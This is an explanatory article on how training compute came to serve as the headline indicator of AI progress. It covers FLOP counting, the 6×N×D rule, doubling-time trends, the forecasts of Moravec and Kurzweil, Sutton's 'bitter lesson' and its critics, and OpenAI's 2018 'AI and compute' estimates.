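# How training compute became the headline indicator of AI progress

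## What training compute is and what an indicator of progress has to do

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model. Between 2018 and 2024, many forecasters came to treat it as the best single measure of how fast AI was advancing. They fitted trends to it and built models that used those trends to predict when future systems would arrive. Officials in the United States and the European Union also wrote training compute thresholds into their rules. The measure's standing has slipped since late 2024 because developers now improve models in ways that the usual count mostly leaves out.

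The unit of training compute is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one addition or one multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for fractions and very large values. A FLOP is an amount of work, while the FLOP per second that chip makers advertise is a speed. Writers often shorten both to "FLOPs", which makes them easy to confuse. In an example from *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), Nvidia's A100, a processor for AI work, can perform 312 trillion FLOP per second, so a week at that speed comes to about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Spreading a training run over more chips shortens the run but doesn't change the number of operations.

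Estimates of training compute depend on a few conventions. Neural networks mostly multiply two numbers and add the product to a running total, and chips often do both in one instruction. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that keeps a public database of AI models, counts this as two FLOP in its guide *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*. Some software tools count it as one, so two estimates of the same run can differ by a factor of two. Precision doesn't affect the count, so a multiplication of two 16-bit numbers counts the same as one of two 32-bit numbers, although chips do the 16-bit one faster. Some papers use a larger unit, the petaflop/s-day, which is 10¹⁵ operations per second for a day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.

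### What happens in a training run

A neural network is a fixed arrangement of multiplications and additions whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. GPT-3, a language model OpenAI described in 2020, has about 175 billion of them. During training, the computer feeds the model text split into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and the model predicts each next token. The computer then measures the error against the real text, calculates what small change to each parameter would reduce it, and makes those changes. It repeats this for each batch of text. Engineers call the prediction the forward pass and the calculation of the changes the backward pass.

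Developers train a model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text from a very large collection. Post-training is everything after that: fine-tuning on worked examples, and reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and the computer adjusts the parameters to make good answers more likely. The newest and most expensive form is reasoning training, which teaches a model to work through long chains of steps. After training, the parameters stay fixed, and running the model to answer people's questions is called inference.

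"Training compute" conventionally means the compute used in the final training run, which produces the released model. It excludes experiments, failed attempts and the training of helper models because, as Epoch AI explained in *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* (2022), researchers rarely publish how much compute their other runs used.

For most of the period, it made little difference whether the count included post-training. Heim and Koessler put fine-tuning at usually around 1 percent of pretraining compute, and at 14 percent in the largest case they knew of, excluding one small robotics model. Post-training still takes a similarly small share of compute for some developers. *EngGPT2* (2026), a technical report on an open language model, lists 5.5 × 10²² FLOP for pretraining out of a total of 5.7 × 10²², with post-training well under 1 percent of the total.

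### The rule of six

For a language model the count reduces to a short formula, which Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, set out:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens the model trains on. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter per token. The forward pass takes two, because the computer multiplies an incoming number by each parameter and adds the product to a sum. The backward pass takes about four. For each layer of the network, the computer calculates how the error changes with the layer's parameters, to correct them, and with the layer's inputs, to carry the correction back to the previous layer. Each of these calculations takes roughly as many operations as the forward pass.

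Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, did this sum for GPT-3. They had 174.6 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, so

6 × (1.746 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹¹) ≈ 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP.

One A100 at its rated speed would need about 32 years for that. Real runs usually reach 30 to 50 percent of rated speed, according to Epoch AI's *Estimation*, so one chip would realistically need between 60 and 110 years. This is why developers use thousands of chips at once.

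Because the formula multiplies size by data, a small model can take more compute to train than a large one. *ÜberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, lists an estimate of 3.7 × 10²³ FLOP for Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B, slightly more than for GPT-3. Qwen3-1.7B has about a hundredth of GPT-3's parameters, but Alibaba trained it on 120 times as many tokens. Its parameter count alone would suggest a model from the 2010s.

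The rule is an approximation with known gaps. Brown and colleagues left out attention, the step in which the model relates each token to the others in the passage, because it took less than 10 percent of the compute in the models they were comparing. The formulas of Kaplan and colleagues imply that attention adds n/(12d) of the remaining compute, where n is the number of tokens the model reads at once and d is the width of its layers, so the omission is larger when developers train on very long passages.

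Mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for any one token, can cause a bigger error. For these models, N must count only the active parameters. Trinity Large, another entry in the *ÜberWeb* table, has 400 billion parameters, of which 13 billion are active. Its training compute is estimated at 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and using all 400 billion parameters in the formula would make the estimate about thirty times too high. When a developer publishes neither parameter nor token counts, estimators instead multiply the number of chips, the hours they ran, their rated speed and an assumed rate of use.

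The same arithmetic gives the compute needed for inference. Generating text requires only the forward pass, so each token takes about 2 FLOP per parameter. Estimates of the compute used in reinforcement learning, such as those in *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) and *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), therefore count 2 FLOP per parameter for every token the model generates and a further 6 for every token used to update it. For GPT-3 in 2020, an answer of 1,000 tokens took about 3.5 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, and the training run used as much compute as about 900 million such answers.

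### Doubling times and logarithmic charts

Training compute has grown exponentially for as long as anyone has records, so researchers quote its growth as a doubling time. A quantity that doubles every T months grows by a factor of 2^(12/T) in a year. Four doubling times recur in the literature. In *AI and compute* (2018), Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez of OpenAI found a doubling time of 3.4 months for the largest training runs from 2012 to 2018. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues found the other three in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022), each for a different period or group of models.

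| Doubling time | Growth in one year | Growth in five years | What it describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4 months | 11.5 times | about 205,000 times | Largest runs, 2012–2018 (*AI and compute*) |
| 5.7 months | 4.3 times | about 1,500 times | Ordinary models, 2010–2022 (Sevilla and colleagues) |
| 9.9 months | 2.3 times | about 67 times | Very large models, 2015–2022 (Sevilla and colleagues) |
| 21.3 months | 1.5 times | about 7 times | All models, 1952–2010 (Sevilla and colleagues) |

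The five-year column shows why a difference of a few months in doubling time matters. A forecaster who assumes a doubling time of 3.4 months when the correct figure is 5.7 will overestimate training compute by a factor of more than 100 within five years. The estimates are also less precise than their decimal points suggest. Sevilla and colleagues give a range of 4.3 to 9.0 months around their estimate of 5.7, which means that compute grows by a factor of between 2.5 and 6.9 each year.

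Epoch AI estimated in 2026 that the training compute of frontier language models had grown roughly 5 times a year since 2020, doubling about every 5.2 months. In its *Data on AI Models*, a frontier model is one that ranked among the ten largest by training compute when it came out. The largest run Epoch AI knows of, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, some 1,600 times GPT-3's total.

Training compute spans too wide a range to read on an ordinary linear chart. In the record Sevilla and colleagues compiled, it runs from about 3 × 10⁴ FLOP in 1952 to 8 × 10²³ around 2022. On a chart one metre tall with the largest model at the top, the 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP at which their first era ends would be a quarter of a nanometre above the bottom, roughly the width of an atom. Researchers therefore use a logarithmic axis, on which each equal step multiplies the value by the same amount, usually ten. Exponential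 growth then appears as a straight line, and a steeper line means a shorter doubling time. A change in the growth rate appears as a bend.

The logarithmic axis makes errors in the estimates hard to see. An estimate that is wrong by a factor of three moves its point by about half an order of magnitude (an order of magnitude is a factor of ten), which is barely visible on a chart spanning nineteen orders of magnitude.

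### What a forecaster wants from an indicator

Indicators of AI progress can measure inputs or outputs. An input indicator measures what goes into AI development, such as compute, money or data. An output indicator measures what the systems can do, such as how well they score on a benchmark (a fixed set of test problems) or how long the tasks they can finish are. An education ministry has a similar choice between counting the years that children spend in school and testing what they know when they leave. People ultimately care about output, so an input indicator is useful only if it is reliably connected to output.

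Amodei and Hernandez nevertheless chose an input as their indicator. They named better algorithms, more data and more compute as three drivers of progress, and argued that only compute was easy to count. Sevilla and colleagues gave much the same reason four years later.

To extrapolate years ahead, a forecaster needs an indicator with a long unbroken record and a fixed unit. It must also be hard to game, available early and stably linked to capability. Heim and Koessler drew up a similar list for regulators, who also want outsiders to be able to verify the figure.

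Training compute has a longer record than any other indicator of AI progress. Sevilla and colleagues assembled 123 milestone systems dating back to 1952, and Epoch AI's database now lists more than 3,200 systems since 1950. No single benchmark could test both a 1959 perceptron and GPT-3. But the compute record is weakest for recent models, because the leading companies stopped publishing the details. Epoch AI rates its estimates as accurate to within a factor of 3, 10 or 31, and its figure for OpenAI's GPT-4, which is based on secondhand reports, is in the least precise class. For some closed models, Epoch AI infers compute from benchmark scores. It warns against using those estimates to study how compute relates to benchmarks, since they were derived from an assumed relationship between the two.

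Training compute is counted in arithmetic operations, a unit that has stayed nearly the same over time. A multiplication in 1952 was the same operation as one today, apart from the number of digits, whereas ten points on one benchmark have no fixed relation to ten points on another.

A developer can game a test by training for it, which raises the score without making the model much better in general. Heim and Koessler argue that compute resists such manipulation because, with methods held fixed, a developer who cuts compute gets a weaker model. They had in mind companies trying to stay under a legal threshold. A forecaster might worry instead about a company that uses extra compute to look impressive. The expense discourages this, since Heim and Koessler put the cost of 10²⁶ operations at about $70 million at 2024 prices. Better methods are harder to deal with because they let a developer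 reach the same performance with less compute. Heim and Koessler reasonably decline to call that evasion, but it still changes what a given amount of compute indicates about a model's performance.

Companies plan large training runs carefully because they are expensive, so they can also estimate the total compute before training starts, whereas a benchmark score requires a model to test. Forecasters can also try to estimate how large a run a given budget will buy in five years.

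The remaining requirement, on which the others depend, is a link to capability. The evidence for it in 2020 was the scaling law, a fitted formula that predicts a model's error from its size, data or compute. But low error in predicting text is not the same as the ability to do useful things, and Heim and Koessler describe compute as imperfectly correlated with error, and error as imperfectly correlated with capability. They also saw that pretraining might come to matter less to what a finished model can do, though they expected any such change to be gradual. At first sight, compute does well on record, unit, gaming and timing. Its link to capability was a finding about pretraining, so forecasters could rely on it for as long as pretraining accounted for most of what a model could do.

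### The main dates

Steps in the rise of compute as an indicator:

- May 2018: OpenAI publishes *AI and compute*.
- January 2020: Kaplan and colleagues publish their scaling laws for language models.
- May 2020: OpenAI describes GPT-3.
- February 2022: Sevilla and colleagues publish their record of 123 systems.
- March 2022: Hoffmann and colleagues, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), revise how to split a compute budget between model size and data.
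- October 2023: President Biden signs Executive Order 14110, with a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations.
- Mid-2024: Epoch AI reports that training compute is growing 4 to 5 times a year.
- August 2024: The EU's AI Act, with a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, enters into force.

Challenges since September 2024:

- September 2024: OpenAI releases o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers.
- January 2025: The Chinese company DeepSeek releases R1, a reasoning model that anyone can download.
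- January 2025: President Trump revokes Executive Order 14110.
- August 2025: OpenAI releases GPT-5.
- February 2026: The scientists behind the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) trace gains increasingly to post-training, as heise online reported in *AI Safety Report 2026*.
- April 2026: *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) appears, with the argument that pretraining scale no longer determines frontier capability.

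## The argument that computation drives AI, from Moravec to the bitter lesson

The belief that AI advances as fast as its computers do is decades older than any record of training runs. Its early defenders had no list of models to plot, so they compared computers with the brain and asked when an affordable machine would match the brain's speed.

### Moravec and the brain

Hans Moravec (1976), in *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence*, blamed AI's disappointing results on computers that were about a million times too slow. He was then working on computer vision at Stanford and reached this figure in two ways. He first estimated that the human visual system performs 10,000 simple operations a second, such as finding edges, on an image of a million points. The PDP-10, his laboratory's mainframe, took 160 seconds to perform one, so it was 1.6 million times too slow. He also calculated that if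 the brain has 40 billion neurons that can each switch on or off a thousand times a second, it can generate 40 trillion bits a second, while the PDP-10 could generate at most 10 million.

Moravec then estimated the cost of closing the gap. A machine somewhat weaker than a PDP-10 cost about $1,000 in bulk, so a million of them would have cost $1 billion. He expected computing to become a hundred times cheaper in the next five years and ten times cheaper in the following five, which would cut the total to $1 million by about 1986.

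Moravec's supervisor John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, wasn't persuaded. In notes from the same month, *Comments on "The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence"*, McCarthy (1976) doubted that existing ideas were sure to produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times the computing power. He also calculated from Moravec's own numbers that a PDP-10 needed 160,000 seconds, just under two days, to process one image fully. Moravec had already used several times that much computer time, so if speed were the only thing missing, a slow machine should already have been able to see, though slowly.

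Moravec partly answered this in his essay, arguing that fast computers also help people find the right programs. Researchers can test rival schemes against each other and keep what works, but they can't try many when each image takes two days. McCarthy conceded that the shortest path to AI might well include the million-fold increase.

Two decades later, in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) made a new estimate of the brain's computing power, based on the retina. The retina detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second. Robot vision programs need about 100 instructions for each detection, so a computer must run at 1,000 MIPS (millions of instructions per second) to match it. The brain is about 100,000 times the size of the retina, which gives 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions a second. He expected home computers to reach that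 speed before 2030.

Moravec checked his figure for the brain against Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second, which would have taken an ordinary computer about 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of Moravec's figure. He thought Kasparov could plausibly apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. The check is weak because Moravec had no separate measurement of that fraction, and a tenth or a hundredth would have sounded just as plausible.

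Moravec's historical evidence is better. From 1960 to 1990 general computing power grew a hundred-thousandfold, yet AI programs ran at about 1 MIPS throughout, because laboratories bought cheaper machines instead of faster ones. Chess was the main visible exception. Computer makers lent their best machines to run chess programs for the publicity, and those programs improved throughout the period. After 1990 the power available to individual AI programs doubled every year, reaching 500 MIPS by 1998. In those years machines began to read print, recognise speech and drive across country. This pattern is what Moravec's theory predicts, but it can't prove that hardware caused the progress, because methods improved too.

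His dates moved a good deal over the years, and Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, set out how.

| When he forecast | Brain's speed (operations per second) | Machine he had in mind | Date of arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 10¹² | A million linked chips, for a few billion dollars | Mid-1980s |
| Late 1970s | 10¹² | A supercomputer, given the effort of a weapons laboratory | About 2000 |
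| Mid-1980s | 10¹³ | A $10,000 computer | 2020 or 2030 |
| Late 1990s | 10¹⁴ | A $1,000 personal computer | About 2030 |

Moravec's predicted date slipped by over forty years mainly because he stopped expecting anyone to pay billions of dollars for the machine. His estimate of the brain's computing power rose a hundredfold, which required fewer than seven extra doublings of computing power per dollar. The price he assumed for the machine fell from billions of dollars to a thousand, which required more than twenty. In 1998 he thought it absurd to tie up a twenty-million-dollar computer to make one artificial human when millions of natural ones were available. But the same paper also gives a reason to use a huge machine, which is that a factory could train a program on it once and copy the result into any number of robots. Developers now justify large training runs in much the same way.

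### Kurzweil's curve

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and author, relied less on anatomy and more on the trend in computing power. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), he plotted how many instructions per second $1,000 bought on 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. That number doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. He concluded that the growth rate was itself growing, and that the growth would outlast Moore's law (the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years), because a new technology had always taken over when an old one reached its limits.

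He estimated that the brain performs 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations a second per connection. Based on his curve, he expected $1,000 to buy as much computing power as one human brain around 2023 and as much as all human brains around 2049.

Kurzweil's figure for the brain is 200 times Moravec's, yet their dates are within a few years of each other. Errors in the target have little effect on the date in an exponential extrapolation. If computing per dollar doubles every year, a tenfold error moves the date by little more than three years. The forecast is far more sensitive to the growth rate, and Kurzweil assumed one that was too high. His figure for the brain corresponds to about 64 of Nvidia's A100 chips, far more than $1,000 bought in 2023.

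Software was a harder problem. Kurzweil called hardware "a necessary but not sufficient condition" and expected scientists to develop the software by copying the design of the brain. In his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, he predicted that a machine would pass as human in conversation by 2029 and that the singularity, a break in history brought on by machine intelligence, would come in 2045. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, a reconstruction of his reasoning, found that he never measured software progress in years or compared it with hardware progress. He argued only that knowledge of the brain was growing exponentially, so his calculation doesn't show that the software would be ready when the hardware was. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a similar case in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), using estimates of the brain's computing power and trends in hardware,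 and concluded that superhuman AI could well arrive in the first third of this century.

All these forecasters asked how fast a computer must be to do a brain's work. None of them counted the operations needed to train a system, although later timeline models used their brain estimates to estimate that number.

### Sutton's essay, step by step

Richard Sutton, a computer scientist based in Canada who helped found reinforcement learning, argued from the history of AI research rather than from an estimate of the brain's computing power. He did so in *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), a post of just over a thousand words dated 13 March.

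He starts from the price of computation, which has fallen exponentially for decades. Researchers tend to work as if the amount available were constant, in which case one of the few ways to improve a system is to build in what people know about the problem, such as the principles of chess or the anatomy of the vocal tract. But over a period slightly longer than a typical project, far more computation becomes available, and the systems that can use it outperform the others. Researchers could in principle pursue both approaches, but time spent on one is not spent on the other, people become attached to their choice, and built-in knowledge tends to complicate a system in ways that make extra computation harder to use.

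Four cases carry the argument.

Most computer chess researchers had tried to build human understanding of the game into their programs. Deep Blue won by searching deeply through possible moves. By Sutton's account, those researchers were not good losers, and they said that brute force wasn't a general strategy and that people didn't play chess that way.

Go followed about twenty years later. Researchers had put enormous effort into avoiding search, which proved useless or worse once others applied search at scale. Learning also mattered. A program played against itself to learn a value function, which estimates how good a position is.

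In the 1970s, the US defence research agency DARPA sponsored a speech recognition competition between systems built on human knowledge of words and phonemes and systems that used statistics. The statistical systems used hidden Markov models, which treat speech as a chain of unseen states and choose the likeliest chain for a given recording. They needed much more computation, and they won. Moravec's 1998 paper describes a descendant, Carnegie Mellon's Sphinx II of 1992, which learned from hundreds of hours of speech by thousands of volunteers. Deep learning later relied even less on built-in knowledge and used even more computation.

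In computer vision, researchers once looked for edges, simple solid shapes, or hand-designed features called SIFT. Neural networks replaced these methods, keeping only convolution (applying the same small filter everywhere in an image) and a few similar assumptions.

Sutton sees the same pattern in these cases. Building in knowledge helps in the short term and satisfies the researcher, but progress then levels off, and the breakthrough comes from methods that scale with computation. Two kinds of method, search and learning, seem to him to scale without limit. Search tries many possibilities and keeps the best, while learning adjusts a system using data or experience. He concludes that researchers should build in the capacity to discover things rather than their own discoveries.

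Moravec had already said much of this. In a 1976 essay, he complained that weak machines forced researchers to hunt for solutions that needed little computation and might not exist. By 1998 he had also noticed that programs for reading print used hand-made detectors when computers ran at 10 MIPS, and learning once they passed 100 MIPS. Sutton added that researchers make the mistake because they think in the short term.

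### From a lesson about methods to a measure of progress

OpenAI published its count of the compute in the largest training runs ten months before Sutton's post. The post gave people who were already tracking compute a reason to think that the number mattered. Chris Maddison's University of Toronto lecture *Large Models* (2025) has a part called "Large Models and Bitter Lessons" and illustrates the growth in compute use with trends that Sevilla and colleagues compiled. The blog New Savanna (2026) quotes a computer-vision researcher, formerly at Oxford, whose hand-crafted network designs lost in early 2021 to a simple system with far more pretraining compute. The loss shocked him and convinced him of what he calls the "Compute Theory of Everything".

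The essay makes a weaker claim, that over decades, families of methods that can absorb more computation eventually beat those that can't. Forecasters who use the largest training run as a measure of progress need the stronger claim that more training compute produces a more capable system from one year to the next. Sutton never says this. He holds that building human knowledge into a system always helps in the short term, so a smaller, cleverer system can lead for years.

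Some of Sutton's evidence involves computation that isn't counted as training compute. Deep Blue, which beat Kasparov, used its computing power to look ahead during the game, and Sutton notes that learning played no big role in it. Deep Blue would rank very low in a table of systems ordered by training compute.

The causes also differ. Sutton's argument relies on the falling price of computation, which benefits anyone who waits. OpenAI calculated that the compute used in the largest training runs doubled every 3.4 months, while even Kurzweil's fastest rate for computing per dollar was one doubling a year. Most of the growth in the largest runs probably came from developers spending more and training for longer, and a budget can't double every few months for decades.

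### The replies

The roboticist Rodney Brooks (2019) answered *The Bitter Lesson* within a week, in *A Better Lesson*. His main objection was that the human ingenuity had only moved elsewhere. Convolution, for example, is a human design that spares a network from having to learn that an object is the same wherever it appears in a picture. People also choose the architecture, plan the training and label the data, and the labels carry knowledge as hand-written rules do. Knowledge that nobody builds in can be missing. Brooks cites a network that mistook a stop sign with tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign, a mistake no person would make, because stop signs are red.

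His other objections were about the limits on computation and the resources it uses. He reported that some computer architects saw the doubling time for computation on a single chip lengthening from one year to twenty. The computers in a self-driving car drew about 2,500 watts, compared with 20 for a brain, and university departments could already not afford the largest training runs. Brooks wanted any comparison of methods to include their total cost, including human effort and carbon emissions.

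Some of these points have held up better than others. The slowdown in chips didn't stop training compute from growing, but the growth has been too expensive for most universities, as he predicted. On vision, the Oxford researcher's experience supports Sutton's view, since a simpler system with more compute beat designs that relied heavily on human insight.

The objection that winning methods embody human insight is strongest for Deep Blue, the case that seems to support Sutton most. Moravec's description of Deep Blue includes a large database of openings and endgames, a scoring function that the team tuned with grandmasters, and chips wired specifically for chess. These details refute the crude reading of Sutton, that computation is enough by itself. They do less damage to his actual claim, which is comparative, because Deep Blue contained less chess knowledge than the programs it displaced.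 The objection still matters for anyone using compute as an indicator, because a count of operations doesn't measure the human insight built into a system.

Other replies concerned data. den Hengst (2019) argued that practical, specialised work had brought the field its datasets and much of its funding, so general methods had built on specialised ones. The same post records a response by Max Welling, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, who also discussed the relative importance of models, data and compute in an interview with TWIML AI. Their relative importance depends on the problem. A learning system can find a problem's structure itself if it has enough examples. When examples are scarce, as with rare diseases or freak road accidents, more computation can't replace them, and a person has to supply the structure. Sutton's four cases come from fields where examples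 are plentiful or where a program can generate its own by playing.

### Sutton on large language models

In the September 2025 podcast interview *Richard Sutton*, Dwarkesh Patel told Sutton that people had used his essay to justify scaling up large language models, and asked whether he agreed. Sutton said that these models clearly use massive computation and will scale "up to the limits of the Internet", but that they also build in a great deal of human knowledge because they learn from text that people wrote. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them, which he said would be another instance of the bitter lesson.

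His reason is that a language model learns what a person would say and gets no feedback from the world about whether it was the right thing to say. Patel objected that developers already train language models with reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, and that some had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton replied that mathematics is closer to planning, since a system can compute the consequences of its assumptions but has to learn the consequences of acting in the physical world. When Patel asked why a language model couldn't at least be the starting point, Sutton conceded that it could be in principle. But he said that researchers could have started from human knowledge and then scaled up in every earlier case, and that in practice this had always turned out badly, perhaps because they got locked into their first approach.

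Sutton put no date on any of this. Developers who add reinforcement learning to language models are betting that he is wrong about the starting point, but the two sides are closer on where the computation will go. Patel thought that the people scaling up language models would agree that the overwhelming share of future compute will go to learning from experience rather than to pretraining on text.

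## How OpenAI counted compute in 2018 and found a 3.4-month doubling time

On 16 May 2018, Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez published *AI and compute*, a post on OpenAI's website that listed trained AI systems and the number of operations used to train each. Moravec, Kurzweil and Sutton had written about how much computing AI needed or could use, but none of them had such a list. Four years later, forecasters were still building on the doubling time that Amodei and Hernandez calculated from it.

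### What Amodei and Hernandez measured

Amodei and Hernandez chose compute because it was "unusually quantifiable", unlike algorithms and data. They called it a key component of AI progress but didn't try to show that it mattered more than the other two. They wrote that more compute seemed to lead predictably to better results within many current domains, but gave no data for this.

They chose to count the compute used to train a single model, rather than the speed of a single chip or the capacity of the largest data centre, because they thought it was most likely to track how powerful the best models are. A data centre can hold far more chips than one training run can use effectively. Training runs usually use more chips by splitting a larger batch of examples among them, but past a certain size, a larger batch improves the network little more per step.

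Amodei and Hernandez measured compute in petaflop/s-days, each about 10²⁰ operations, and compared the unit to the kilowatt-hour. They estimated the operations the chips actually performed, not their rated maximum, and ignored ensembles, which combine the outputs of several separately trained networks.

OpenAI's chart *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* shows fifteen systems. OpenAI included results that were relatively well known, used a lot of compute for their time, and came with enough information to estimate that compute. One of the earliest is AlexNet, the image-recognition network that won the ImageNet competition in September 2012. The latest, from the end of 2017, are AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, DeepMind programs that learned board games by playing against themselves.

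### AlexNet counted twice

When a paper described its network in enough detail, Amodei and Hernandez counted the operations directly. AlexNet needs about 0.75 billion multiply-and-add pairs to process one image. Multiplying by six, as in the rule for language models, accounts for the two operations in each pair and for the backward pass. AlexNet's developers trained it on 1.2 million images, 90 times each.

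1.2 million × 90 × 0.75 billion × 2 × 3 ≈ 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, or 0.0054 petaflop/s-days

(The inputs as printed multiply to 4.9 × 10¹⁷, so Amodei and Hernandez probably worked with unrounded figures.)

When a paper gave too little detail, OpenAI multiplied the number of chips by their rated speed, the training time and an assumed utilization rate. The AlexNet paper reported training for five to six days on two GTX 580 graphics cards, each rated at 1.58 trillion operations a second.

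2 × 1.58 trillion × 5.5 days × 0.33 ≈ 5.0 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, or 0.0058 petaflop/s-days

The weak point of this method is its assumption about how much of a chip's rated speed training used. Unless they had better information, Amodei and Hernandez assumed 33 percent for graphics chips and 17 percent for ordinary processors, based on their own experience. They warned that the method could easily be wrong by a factor of two, and occasionally more. For five of the systems, they published both calculations.

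| System | Operations counted (petaflop/s-days) | Chip time (petaflop/s-days) | Chip time compared with count |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (images) | 0.0054 | 0.0058 | 7% higher |
| Seq2Seq (translation) | 0.085 | 0.093 | 9% higher |
| VGG (images) | 0.098 | 0.12 | 22% higher |
| Deep Speech 2 (speech) | 0.30 | 0.25 | 17% lower |
| Neural Architecture Search (network design) | 22 | 31 | 41% higher |

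The two methods agree well, but inside knowledge may have helped in one case. For Deep Speech 2, whose first author was Amodei, the chip-time calculation assumes 50 percent utilization instead of 33. At 33 percent, it would have given about 0.16 petaflop/s-days, roughly half the direct count.

The least certain estimate on the chart is for Google's translation system. Amodei and Hernandez had a training time only for a smaller dataset than the production system used. The production system trained on 100 to 1,000 times as much data but went through it once instead of ten times, so it needed 10 to 100 times the compute. They multiplied by the square root of 10 × 100, about 32, and arrived at 79 petaflop/s-days. The right multiplier could be three times higher or lower.

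OpenAI aimed for estimates correct within a factor of two to three, and checked most of them with the people who had built the systems. Errors of this size have little effect on the trend because the systems' training compute varies so widely. If the estimate for AlphaGo Zero were three times too high, the doubling time between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero would be 3.7 months instead of 3.4.

### The result and its correction

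Training compute grew more than 300,000-fold between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero. *Interpreting AI compute trends* (Ryan Carey, 2018) puts AlphaGo Zero's total at 1,860 petaflop/s-days, or about 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP. If compute had doubled every two years, as in Moore's law, it would have grown only sevenfold.

Amodei and Hernandez attributed part of the growth to better chips, but most of it to researchers who kept finding ways to use more chips at once and were willing to pay for them. From 2012 to 2014, most results used one to eight graphics chips. From 2014 to 2016, the large projects used 10 to 100, and each chip was several times faster. After 2016, new methods let researchers spread the work across more chips. One was architecture search, in which a program trains thousands of candidate networks to find a good design.

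The post originally gave a doubling time of 3.5 months and compared it with an 18-month Moore's law. AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* (2018), published a day later, preserves that wording and the chart's caption, in which the fitted line doubles every 3.43 months. OpenAI later changed the headline figure to 3.4 months and the Moore's law figure to two years. The shorter doubling time raises the implied growth over five years from about 145,000 times to about 205,000 times.

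Both figures spread. Carey used 3.5 months in July 2018, as did *On AI and Compute*, a forum post from March 2019. Stanford's AI Index 2019, an annual survey of the field, repeated the 3.4-month figure, as ZME Science's *AI is outpacing Moore's Law* reported. Few of these retellings mention how small the sample was.

The original post cautioned that massive compute sometimes only exposes the shortcomings of current algorithms, and that past trends can't show how long this one will last. Cost would eventually limit the number of chips, and physics would limit their efficiency. The post still argued that it would be a mistake to be confident that the trend would stop in the short term. Most neural network computing then went into running models, so companies had large fleets of chips they could switch to training. Carey quotes OpenAI's chief technology officer, Greg Brockman, telling a US House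 committee that the company expected the trend to continue for another five years on proven hardware.

### The 2019 addendum

In November 2019, Girish Sastry and three colleagues at OpenAI published an addendum to the post that added ten older systems, starting with the perceptron of 1959, an early neural network. In the combined data, compute doubled about every two years until 2012, roughly in step with Moore's law, and every 3.4 months after that.

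The older estimates are much rougher. Computers differed widely, and many papers left out the details, so OpenAI aimed only for the right order of magnitude. Ten points spread over half a century also can't date a change very precisely. Sastry and colleagues thought the earlier pace probably reflected how much compute people could use and how much they were willing to spend, but said the data alone didn't settle it. The estimate of that pace has held up. Sevilla and colleagues found a doubling time of 21.3 months for the years to 2010, using almost twice as many systems.

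Sastry and colleagues also noticed that the compute record shows little trace of the "AI winters", the periods when funding for AI collapsed. This is partly because, as they explain in a footnote, they left out expert systems, programs built from hand-written rules, which attracted much of the investment before 2012. Expert systems have no training runs, so their booms and busts can't appear on a chart of training compute.

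The addendum included no new systems. *The computing power needed to train AI is now rising seven times faster than ever before* (2019), a news report on the addendum, noted that the chart lacked Google's language model BERT, OpenAI's own GPT-2 and DeepMind's StarCraft program AlphaStar. By then, 25 months after AlphaGo Zero, a system on the trend line would have needed more than 160 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, and no known system came near that.

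### How the choice of systems steepened the line

Choosing results that "used a lot of compute for their time" makes a trend steeper only if the gap between the largest runs and ordinary ones widens during the period. If the largest runs always used a hundred times as much compute as ordinary ones, their trend line would be higher but would rise at the same rate. The gap began to widen in late 2015. According to Sevilla and colleagues, large companies then started training a few systems with 10 to 100 times more compute than the existing trend implied.

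The early systems on OpenAI's chart are mostly ordinary projects, and the last ones are flagships. Dropout, from 2012, was trained on one graphics chip in four days. Deep Speech 2, published in December 2015, 39 months after AlexNet, used about 56 times AlexNet's compute, a doubling every 6.7 months. AlphaGo Zero came 22 months later and used about 6,200 times the compute of Deep Speech 2. So most of the 300,000-fold growth took place in less than two years, at a rate no one had reason to expect from the previous three.

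Amodei and Hernandez also applied their rule loosely. Their chart includes DQN, a 2013 DeepMind program that learned to play Atari video games, at 0.000027 petaflop/s-days. AlexNet had used 200 times as much a year earlier, so DQN hardly used a lot of compute for its time. A very low point near the start of a chart makes the fitted line steeper.

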